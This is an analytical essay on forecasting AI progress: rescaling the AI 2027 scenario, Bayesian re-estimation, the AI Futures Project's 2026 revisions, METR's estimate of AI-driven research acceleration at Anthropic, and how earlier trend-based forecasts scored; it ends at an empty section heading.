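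Both curves were supposed to represent the same scenario and reach the milestone at about the same time, but they differ in how much of the growth comes early. Rescaling one curve by 1.04 puts the start of the takeoff in December 2026, while rescaling the other by 0.66 puts it around the end of November 2027. A mistake in a curve's early shape wouldn't matter to someone reading off the final date, but it shifts the forecast by about a year when the forecaster uses the early part to correct the later part.

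The correct choice between the chart and the model isn't obvious. Readers saw the chart, and a forecaster who switches to a more favorable curve afterward is no longer being held to a prediction. But the model was also public in April 2025, and it was what the Project had built to answer the question.

Drawing the curve more carefully won't remove the problem. In the typical run of the old model, the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 is about three working weeks. On a path through the newer model that was set by hand to match AI 2027's speed, it is about a year. These two versions of being "on schedule" differ by four doublings. Naam's estimate of 26.7 hours for September 2026 is about two doublings short of the first target and six short of the second.

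### A starting value that was too high

Uplift's grade of 17%, the lowest in the February table, doesn't mean that uplift grew at 17% of the predicted speed, because the AI Futures Project later concluded that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high. The team wrote AI 2027 before METR published its randomised trial of AI coding tools, in which experienced open-source developers took longer on their tasks when they could use early-2025 AI. The project also concluded that uplift at the end of 2025 was about where it had thought uplift was at the beginning of the year.

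In an invented example, a scenario puts uplift at 1.3 in April and predicts a steady rise to 1.6 over nine months. Actual uplift is 1.05 in April and rises to 1.35 over the same period. It has grown by 0.3, as predicted, but the scenario reaches 1.35 after only 1.5 months, so the pace multiplier is 1.5 divided by 9, or about 0.17.

Uplift in the example is seven and a half months behind schedule and will stay that far behind. If the forecaster divides by 0.17 anyway, the predicted start of the takeoff moves from January 2027 to the middle of 2035.

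In discussion under the grading, a team member said that the low starting value "arguably" made the result unfairly harsh. The hedge is reasonable, because uplift did fall short, and a takeoff that depends on AI doing useful research can't begin until uplift is high enough. But it is a mistake to express a late start as a slow speed and then average it with measures of speed. The AI Futures Project acknowledged in August that this framing fits uplift badly, but kept uplift in the average.

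Uplift is also hard to measure. Most of the evidence comes from asking staff how much faster they work, and their answers vary widely. One reader pointed out that the speed-ups reported for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%.

### When one multiplier is not enough

Rescaling assumes that whatever slowed the first part of the scenario will slow every later part by the same proportion. With separate multipliers for the months before and during the takeoff, the formula becomes:

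> months until the takeoff ends = 21 ÷ p₁ + 11 ÷ p₂

Observations from 2025 provide an estimate of p₁ but almost no information about p₂. With p₁ fixed at 0.65, varying p₂ greatly changes when the takeoff ends.

| Pace during the takeoff | Takeoff ends |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | November 2028 |
| 0.65 | May 2029 |
| 0.3 | January 2031 |

The pace during the takeoff could differ from the pace in 2025 because it depends on different things. In 2025 people did most of the research, and budgets and construction schedules set much of the pace. During the takeoff, AI does most of the research, and the pace depends on how much faster it works and whether a shortage of computing power holds it back. A disappointing score on SWE-bench is poor evidence about either. Kokotajlo himself didn't apply the multiplier to this stage. In February he expected the takeoff to last about one year, close to the scenario's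 original length, while the adjusted calendar had it lasting two.

The scenario could also be right about the early stages and wrong about later ones. One commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* found the scenario plausible until the start of 2027, when a fictional model called Agent-2 makes human researchers largely unnecessary, but expected that this step would not happen. The commenter's predictions for 2025 would have been similar to the scenario's, so a grade of 65%, or even 100%, couldn't show which was right. The third step of the method is meant to detect when events have diverged from the scenario, but the Project gives no rule for deciding when that has happened, and it continued rescaling after noticing the missing events in China.

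A multiplier below 1 may also reflect how people write scenarios. Another commenter argued that a story will tend to run too fast if its author repeatedly asks what is most likely to happen next. A step that should take three months can finish at most three months early, but it can be a year late. Lifland replied that the team had worked only partly this way. Still, the team chose 2027 because it was the single most likely year, and their median dates were later, so they expected the world to fall behind the scenario to some degree. Someone with a median of mid-2028 for automated coding would have expected a pace of 0.54, so an observed pace of 0.65 would have been a reason to move that date earlier.

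By late 2026, AI was progressing through different parts of the scenario at very different speeds. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was already accelerating AI progress as much as the scenario predicts for five months later. Counting from METR's October assessment, that is March 2027, when the superhuman coder arrives in the scenario. No company had announced a superhuman coder, and OpenAI's agents were still failing at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks its researchers gave them. The pace multiplier since April 2025 was nearly 1.3 for research speed and clearly below 1 for replacing programmers.

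## Re-estimating the forecast as data arrive

A pace multiplier replaces the expected speed of progress with the observed speed, which discards the evidence behind the expectation. Bayesian updating instead takes a weighted average of the expected and observed growth rates, with more weight on the more precise one.

### Weighing an observed rate against an expected one

In the earlier example, a 1-hour time horizon was supposed to double twice a year until it reached 1,024 hours, but it doubled only once in the first year. Let s be the standard error of the expected rate and u the standard error of the observed one. If both errors follow a normal distribution, then:

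> combined rate = w × observed rate + (1 − w) × expected rate
>
> w = s² ÷ (s² + u²)

If the two rates are equally precise, w is one half, and the combined rate is 1.5 doublings a year. The nine doublings that remain at month 12 take six years at that rate, so the milestone arrives in month 84.

| Weight on the observed rate | Combined rate (doublings a year) | Wait from month 12 | Arrival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
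| 0 | 2 | 54 months | month 66 |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 62 months | month 74 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 72 months | month 84 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 86 months | month 98 |
| 1 | 1 | 108 months | month 120 |

A weight of 0 gives the date for a level shortfall, and a weight of 1 gives the date for a rate shortfall. The date moves faster towards the bottom of the table because the wait is inversely proportional to the rate.

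If each test has a standard error of about half a doubling, a rate calculated from two tests a year apart has a standard error of about 0.7 doublings a year. Equal weights therefore suit a forecaster whose expected rate had about the same standard error. A forecaster whose expected rate came from a long record and had a standard error of 0.35 would give the slow year a weight of only 0.2 and put the milestone in month 72.

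A second slow year would halve the error in the observed rate. The less certain forecaster would then give the observed rate a weight of 0.8. Eight doublings would remain at month 24, and the forecaster would expect the milestone in month 104.

Lasting shocks reduce the weight on the first slow year, since a technology can have one bad year without growing more slowly afterwards. If such shocks are typically half a doubling a year, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the forecast date moves from month 84 to month 79. The forecaster should also adjust the estimate of the present level, because part of the shortfall may be test error. Without lasting shocks, the best estimate for month 12 is about 2.4 hours instead of the measured 2, which moves the forecast date from month 84 to month 82.

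Averaging the rates makes sense if every rate between 1 and 2 is plausible. A forecaster may instead believe that the slow year was either a one-time delay or the start of permanently slower growth. The milestone would arrive in month 66 in the first case and month 120 in the second. If the two cases are equally likely, the average date is month 93, which is 27 months from either possible arrival.

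### A new model, then a shorter doubling time

The AI Futures Project publishes many of the inputs to its forecasts, which makes it possible to see which part changed in each revision.

The AI Futures Model, released on 31 December 2025, replaced the earlier model. It simulates AI research in three stages. AI first automates coding, then automates research taste (the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from them), and then progress accelerates as AI does the research. The model uses the time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. Kokotajlo's median forecast for its arrival was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032.

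Press reports exaggerated the change. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of a clarification the Project published in January, the Guardian, the Washington Post and the Independent compared the old most likely year with the new median. A forecast with a long tail of late dates has a median well after its most likely year, so part of the reported delay came from switching statistics.

In April 2026 the Project kept the model and changed its inputs. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% time horizon he thought AC required, from 3 years to 1, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

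The arrival-date formula shows roughly how much each of Kokotajlo's changes mattered. This estimate assumes that the best 80% time horizon was 1 hour at the end of 2025, about a fifth of Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon, and that a year of work is 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Required horizon | Wait | Arrival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.5 months | 3 years | 69 months | September 2031 |
| 5.5 months | 1 year | 60 months | January 2031 |
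| 4 months | 3 years | 50 months | March 2030 |
| 4 months | 1 year | 44 months | August 2029 |

Together the changes make the forecast date 25 months earlier. The shorter doubling time accounts for 16 to 19 of those months, depending on which change is applied first. The Project's own dates are earlier because its model allows progress to accelerate. Lifland's revision also suggests that the doubling time mattered most, since his median moved about as far as Kokotajlo's and the Project reported no cut to his required horizon.

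The shorter doubling time came partly from new progress and partly from better measurement. The Project cited results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and also METR's expanded set of tasks, which had made the trend steeper even without new models.

Opus 4.6 contributed to both of Kokotajlo's changes. Its measured time horizon supported a faster trend, and his impression of the model led him to lower the requirement. Using Opus 4.6 for both changes counts the same evidence twice unless the model was more useful than its time horizon implied.

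### Uplift and revenue as indicators

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added revenue and coding uplift to the model as alternatives to the time horizon. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' coding. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so the simple version of the method extrapolates uplift − 1, the speed that AI adds.

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was currently 2, that the added speed doubled every 5 months, and that AC required an uplift of 20. The added speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

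> 5 months × log₂(19 ÷ 1) = 21 months

Counting from mid-August 2026, AC arrives in May 2028. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Doublings needed | Wait | AC arrives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.2 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Present uplift is 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 months | spring 2030 |
| Present uplift is 4 | 2.7 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 months | November 2027 |
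| AC requires an uplift of 32 | 5.0 | 25 months | September 2028 |

Raising the uplift required for AC from 20 to 32, the full model's median, moves the forecast date less than four months later. Error in the estimate of present uplift is a bigger problem, because when uplift is close to 1, a small error in it produces a large proportional error in the added speed (uplift minus 1).

Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04 comes from a follow-up to METR's trial of AI coding tools. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for developers returning from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. These are uplifts of about 1.2 and 1.04, though both confidence intervals include the possibility of no effect. METR thinks the true uplift could be much higher, because the experiment tended to miss the developers and tasks that AI helped most. At the other extreme, Anthropic's staff reported an average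 uplift of 4 in an April survey.

The doubling time comes mainly from surveys of this kind. The staff estimates rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the added speed (the estimate minus 1) grew from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The Project lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

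The Project acknowledges that staff probably overestimate uplift, but argues that this affects the doubling time only if the bias is growing. That is true if staff exaggerate the added speed by a constant factor. But if they exaggerate their total speed by a constant 20%, the true uplifts are 1.04 and 3.33, and the added speed doubled every 1.2 months.

Other surveys show much slower growth. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, people estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. The added value (the multiple minus 1) doubles in 7 months at the first year's growth rate and in 20 months at the rate forecast for the second. Value isn't the same as coding speed, and METR had some doubts about the size of the answers. In a separate review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff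 survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

Code output gives a less subjective estimate. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that this implies an uplift factor of more than 2 for researchers' work overall if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

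Revenue is easier to measure, but it depends on more than capability. The Project found that leading AI companies' revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. A forecaster can guess how much revenue a company will have when it reaches AC, then convert that figure into an ECI score. If the guess is wrong by a factor of ten, the score is wrong by 15 points, or about a year of progress at the rate the Project used in August.

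Combined revenue can also appear to accelerate when no company is growing faster than before. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total increases, combined growth approaches tenfold even if both companies keep growing at their old rates.

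The Project's authors combined the three indicators with their own weights and adjusted the results by judgement.

| Forecaster | 10% chance of AC by | Median | 90% chance of AC by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's median was about seven months earlier than in April, but forecasters differed by more than that. Lifland's median was more than two years later than Kokotajlo's, although they used the same model and much the same evidence.

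### METR's evidence from inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic in November led to a much larger revision. The assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, hiring and AI use.

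The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), AECI rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 afterwards. METR's best estimate of the speed-up was 1.9, and it guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase. The AI-driven acceleration is then 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. The right-hand column below shows the results of the same calculation for METR's other estimates.

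| Estimate | Speed-up | AI-driven part, if AI's share is 80% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 1.4 to 2.4 |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Values that would not surprise METR | 1.3 to 3 | 1.2 to 2.6 |

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower result with all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

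The 80% is the weakest number in the calculation. It is METR's guess, and it applies only to October 2026. METR thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration when it began in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life".

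It is also unclear how far the result applies beyond benchmarks. AECI mostly covers well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models score near the maximum on a growing number of them. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Anthropic redacted important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR's judgement.

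There is some reason to place that trust in METR. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access and free use of their models. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions.

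Anthropic's own figures were similar. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models to be low, but thought the models might already have passed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

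### Other readings of the same graph

METR's graph covers only a few dozen months and a small number of models, so readers have fitted other trend lines to it. They disagree mainly about whether Anthropic made a one-time gain or began to improve at a faster rate. When progress falls below a forecast, the corresponding question is whether the shortfall is in the level or the rate.

Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models on METR's graph show that Claude Mythos Preview was not a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend, which the public models alone leave possible, because the unreleased models continue the faster growth. Including them also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

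A jump and a faster rate can occur together. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used Claude to redraw the graph with a jump at Mythos Preview and found that the rate after it was 1.63 times the old one. The ratio was 1.69 if the faster growth started ten weeks later, to give researchers time to learn to use the model. If AI accounts for 80% of the 1.63-fold speed-up, the AI-driven acceleration is 1.5 instead of 1.7. dprkay guessed that progress had been about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and had only recently become twice as fast.

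dprkay also lists explanations that don't involve AI. The error bars are wide enough for the change to be noise. Two of the eleven Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred an explanation that Anthropic had redacted except for the words "non-AI factor".

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread the blogger opened in 2024, offers a more specific alternative. On the public ECI, OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's did not double until late 2025. This leads nostalgebraist to suspect that Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning as OpenAI, a year later. Few people credited AI coding agents with the earlier speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough to cause it.

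This explanation fits METR's lower result for all developers, since progress in the best models overall would accelerate less than progress at a company that was catching up. METR is confident that training compute didn't cause the acceleration. That counts against the simplest version of the explanation, in which Anthropic just did more training, but it doesn't rule out a better training method. Most of the evidence that could settle the question is redacted.

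### Filtering simulated futures

Lifland and colleagues used the estimate of 1.7 to revise their forecast. Their milestone was now the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had estimated a 50% chance that SAR would arrive before 2029. Under his model, the chance of an AI-driven acceleration of at least 1.7 by November had been below 4%.

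The AI Futures Model runs many simulations, each with newly drawn values for the uncertain inputs, such as how quickly research taste improves. The forecasters kept only the simulations in which AI-driven acceleration in November 2026 matched METR's estimate. Among these, the median arrival date for SAR was February 2027.

This is Bayesian updating by simulation. It keeps only the trajectories that fit the observation, along with the combinations of inputs that produced them. In most of those trajectories, AI already had good research taste in September 2026, typically equal to a median human researcher's.

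The forecasters then added a second condition, that the acceleration had been 1.2 in May 2026. This moved the forecast date for SAR later. To illustrate, suppose the added speed doubles at a constant pace and SAR arrives when the acceleration reaches 8.

| Trajectory | May 2026 | November 2026 | SAR arrives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.1 | 1.2 | June 2029 |
| B | 1.2 | 1.7 | October 2027 |
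| C | 1.05 | 1.7 | April 2027 |

The November condition removes A and keeps B and C. B and C have the same acceleration in November, but C started lower and is rising faster, so it reaches SAR sooner. The May condition removes C and leaves B. In the real model, trajectories that met the first condition typically rose more steeply than from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months, so the second condition removed many of the fastest ones.

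A weakness of the method is that few trajectories survive. Those that do come from the edges of the forecasters' distributions, which people usually think about less carefully than the middle. If the least improbable way for the model to reach 1.7 is an unlikely value of one input, the filter will favour that explanation even if the real cause is something the model leaves out.

Filtering on 1.7 also ignores the uncertainty in METR's estimate. Suppose the model's median for November had been 1.25, with a 4% chance of 1.7 or more, and that METR's range of 1.2 to 2.6 is a 90% interval. With normal errors on a logarithmic scale, the average of the two estimates, weighted by their precision, is about 1.4. A forecaster who trusted both the model and the measurement would expect less acceleration than 1.7, and a later SAR than filtering on 1.7 implies.

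The filtered model's implications about research taste are easier to check than its dates. METR found that AI couldn't yet make major contributions to training by itself, which makes a high level of taste less plausible. But Halstead had pointed in August to preliminary tests in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste, although only on tasks with checkable answers.

The forecasters also used several simpler methods, most of which leave out any further acceleration from automation.

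| Method | SAR arrives |
| --- | --- |
| AI Futures Model, filtered on 1.7 in November | February 2027 |
| Research taste, if the recent rate of progress continues | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| Uplift reported by AI company staff | mid-2028 |

All the forecasters concluded that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if companies didn't deliberately slow down. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. METR's assessment was the largest reason for the change, but not all the dates depend on the filter. Extrapolating the recent rate of progress, without further acceleration, was enough to put SAR in 2027.

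Other forecasters also moved their dates earlier. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the AI researcher Paul Christiano and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel among them, and says that many sceptics remained. Since these forecasters were responding to the same report, their agreement adds little evidence that the report is right.

### Changing a parameter or changing the model

The April revision shortened the doubling time, which is a parameter of the model. New measurements favoured the shorter end of the range the model already allowed, so the rest of the forecast could stay as it was.

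In August the Project found a problem in its model that adjusting the parameters could not fix. The model treated the current pace of progress as the pace people would have achieved without AI. This was nearly true when AI contributed little, but as AI began to speed up research, the model would have counted part of its contribution twice, first as human progress and again as AI's. The forecast dates would then have been too early, so the Project changed the calculation.

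November's surprise could have either kind of cause. A result that had less than a 4% chance under a model is a reason to doubt the model, but how strong a reason depends on how likely the result was under the alternative. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to a rival model, under which an acceleration of at least 1.7 had a 25% chance. If it had a 4% chance under the original model, observing it raises the probability of the rival to 41%. If the result was also unlikely under the rival, it would hardly help the forecaster choose between the two models, and a measurement error would become a better explanation.

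Lifland and colleagues considered both new parameter values and changes to the model, but called their analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. Until they know what caused the surprise, they can't easily say how it should affect the later stages of the forecast. If they had underestimated today's research taste, a higher starting value would be enough. But if research taste matters more to progress than the model assumes, every later stage would speed up as well.

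A forecaster who adds parameters to explain a surprise can guard against fitting noise by penalising the extra complexity. In Epoch AI's comparison of curves, one method used the Bayesian information criterion to choose between a straight line and a line with a break. This score rewards a close fit and penalises each added parameter, so a break that only fits noise shouldn't improve the fit enough to offset the penalty.

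Forecasters who use all their evidence shouldn't be able to predict whether their next revision will move the date earlier or later. The Project moved its dates earlier in April, August and November. Three revisions in the same direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time, so this is only a slight sign that the model had been reacting too slowly.

Forecasters can allow for errors they haven't found, but they have to decide whether those errors are more likely to make the forecast too early or too late. For AI 2027, Lifland's model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, and he put his own median in 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes. In August 2026 he thought 2030 looked closer to the truth, and he again set his forecast later than the model's, though by less. Three months later he expected a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027. Some of the unknown mistakes had made the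 model too slow, and moving the forecast later couldn't correct for those.

It also helps to say beforehand what evidence would change a forecast, and by how much. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* did this for uplift. It defined a fourfold speed-up as AI help as valuable as having every employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. The author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached this, but wrote that believing it had would radically shorten his timelines. Cotra's November estimate of about 10 for Anthropic used the same kind of measure.

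## How trend-based AI forecasts have scored

Most of the forecasts so far are for dates still in the future. People have begun to score some shorter-range AI forecasts whose dates have arrived, and others that progress has already exceeded. A forecast can miss because it assumes the wrong growth rate, starting level, or milestone level. It can also predict the measured quantity correctly but be wrong about how that quantity relates to real effects.

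### A survey of forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024, the AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project analysed the 421 responses together. Most participants came through the AI Digest's newsletter or posts on X, and 73% reported some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

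| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software bugs | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 41% |
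| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, so some people answered without knowing about it.

The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. The RE-Bench result is uncertain because it comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and stronger models might have scored higher.

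Forecasters underestimated the rate of progress on Cybench. Many thought the tasks were hard and didn't extrapolate the existing scores. Some also expected companies to hide good results, since a high score would suggest that a model was dangerous. On SWE-bench, forecasters overestimated progress, expecting scores to rise quickly to near the maximum. Epoch AI had run many models on that benchmark, and together they had solved only 87% of the problems, slightly less than the survey expected from a single model.

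The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, and about half of that error was in the starting level. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used an August figure for OpenAI, but by December OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning about $6.4 billion a year. The median forecast implies 3.4-fold growth, which would have turned $6.4 billion into about $22 billion. The rest of the error was in the growth rate, since revenue grew 4.8-fold.

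The forecast of public concern went wrong in linking AI progress to its real-world effects. Forecasters who expected the largest rise in concern thought job losses and safety worries would make AI a leading political issue within a year. Benchmarks improved about as much as survey respondents expected, but the share of Americans naming technology as the top problem hardly moved.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

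Ajeya Cotra came third in the 2025 survey, although she too expected revenue of only about $17 billion. In January 2026, she published a median forecast of 24 hours for the best 50% time horizon at the end of that year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. She had extended the historical trend from Claude Opus 4.5 and raised the result a little.

Two weeks later, METR (2026) published its revised trends. Starting from Opus 4.5's new figure of 5.3 hours, another year of growth gives 19 hours on the trend since 2019, 37 on the trend since 2023 and 92 on the trend since 2024. The highest of these is more than two doublings above the lowest, while Cotra's interval of 15 to 40 hours spanned only 1.4 doublings. Cotra gave too little weight to the possibility that the fastest rate would continue.

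Then METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The model had come out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the increase was more than half of what Cotra had expected for the whole year. The estimate alone proved little because its confidence interval was so wide, but Cotra also looked at the individual tasks. METR's set had 19 software tasks of more than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. By early March she thought it no longer plausible that AI would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December, and she guessed that the time horizon would be more than 100 hours by then.

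One of her colleagues at METR had suggested a reason to expect even faster growth. A month of programming is easier to divide among several workers than an hour of it, so the time a large team needs may be a better measure of difficulty than the time one person needs. If that is right, time horizons should grow superexponentially once tasks are long enough to divide.

METR's November update showed steady exponential growth instead, and Faisal reported that it put GPT-6 Astra at tasks of about a working week. If that means 40 hours, Cotra's January median was 0.7 doublings too low and her March guess was at least 1.3 doublings too high. Both errors are approximate, because METR has changed its tasks and newer models have come out since. But her January forecast may prove more accurate than her March revision.

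Cotra also forecast a score of 169 on the ECI. This was close to pure extrapolation, since the record was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. The extra five points equal about four months of progress at the rate Cotra used, though Epoch changed its method for calculating the index during the year.

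She also made ten forecasts about particular tasks. For each of five kinds of work, she named an easier task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. She scored them in August in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI systems had clearly beaten a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and they had probably produced a simple story-based game. They had also proved new mathematical results, although some people doubted that AI could write the results up well enough for a top journal. Nobody had reported an AI planning a wedding from start to finish.

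Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities implied about five successes by the end of the year. If successes arrive evenly, that means about three by mid-August, when about 60% of the forecast period had passed. Four successes by then would be about a third more than predicted, but only two were clear, which is about a third fewer. She also warned that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

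### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts from several groups with what had happened by October. The general public had underestimated progress the most, along with superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. AI researchers were closer but had also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as events they expected in six months mostly took six to eighteen months.

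Todd's own forecasts included a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, but the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% a year earlier. Both forecasts set the rate of improvement too low. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster growth of 2024 would continue, so he often chose a figure halfway between the fast trend and the slow one.

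He also misjudged what steady progress looks like on a benchmark. At low scores, going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. Scores can't keep doubling, so near the top the odds of success are a better measure, and METR's curve uses them. Doubling the odds raises a 60% score only to 75%.

The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem as important as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in the FrontierMath benchmark, and coming up with new ideas in mathematical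 research.

Revenue also grew faster than most people expected. Superforecasters predicted $90 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project found too fast overall, projected that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of the year may be too high.

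These misses are correlated. Benchmark scores, time horizons and revenue all rose faster after AI companies introduced reasoning models, so a forecaster who expected the old rates to continue would have underestimated all three. Eighteen months of forecasts therefore provide much less evidence about forecasting skill than the same number of independent forecasts would. If growth had returned to the old rates in 2025, the same cautious forecasts would have scored well.

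### A panel that expected the old rate

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey run from 20 April to 11 May 2026. When the survey began, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours 6 minutes.

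An increase from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in just over eight months is one doubling every seven months, the rate METR had published for 2019 to 2025. Extrapolating METR's trend since 2023 would have given nearly 6 hours. Todd had forecast 6 hours and thought in October that the forecast was on track. So the panel's error was mainly in the rate, and even a forecaster who had read only METR's January update could have avoided it.

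The panel also forecast when AI would complete 8-hour tasks with 80% success. The median dates were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. All three are later than a simple extrapolation gives. Even with a doubling time of seven months, a horizon of 1.5 hours would grow to 8 hours by September 2027.

The experts' two median answers imply a sharp slowdown. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours at the start of 2030 is only 1.2 doublings in three years, a doubling time of more than two years. The two medians may come from different people, and some panelists may have thought that METR would become unable to measure such long tasks. But neither the old trend nor the new one supports a slowdown of that size.

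### "Situational Awareness" after two years

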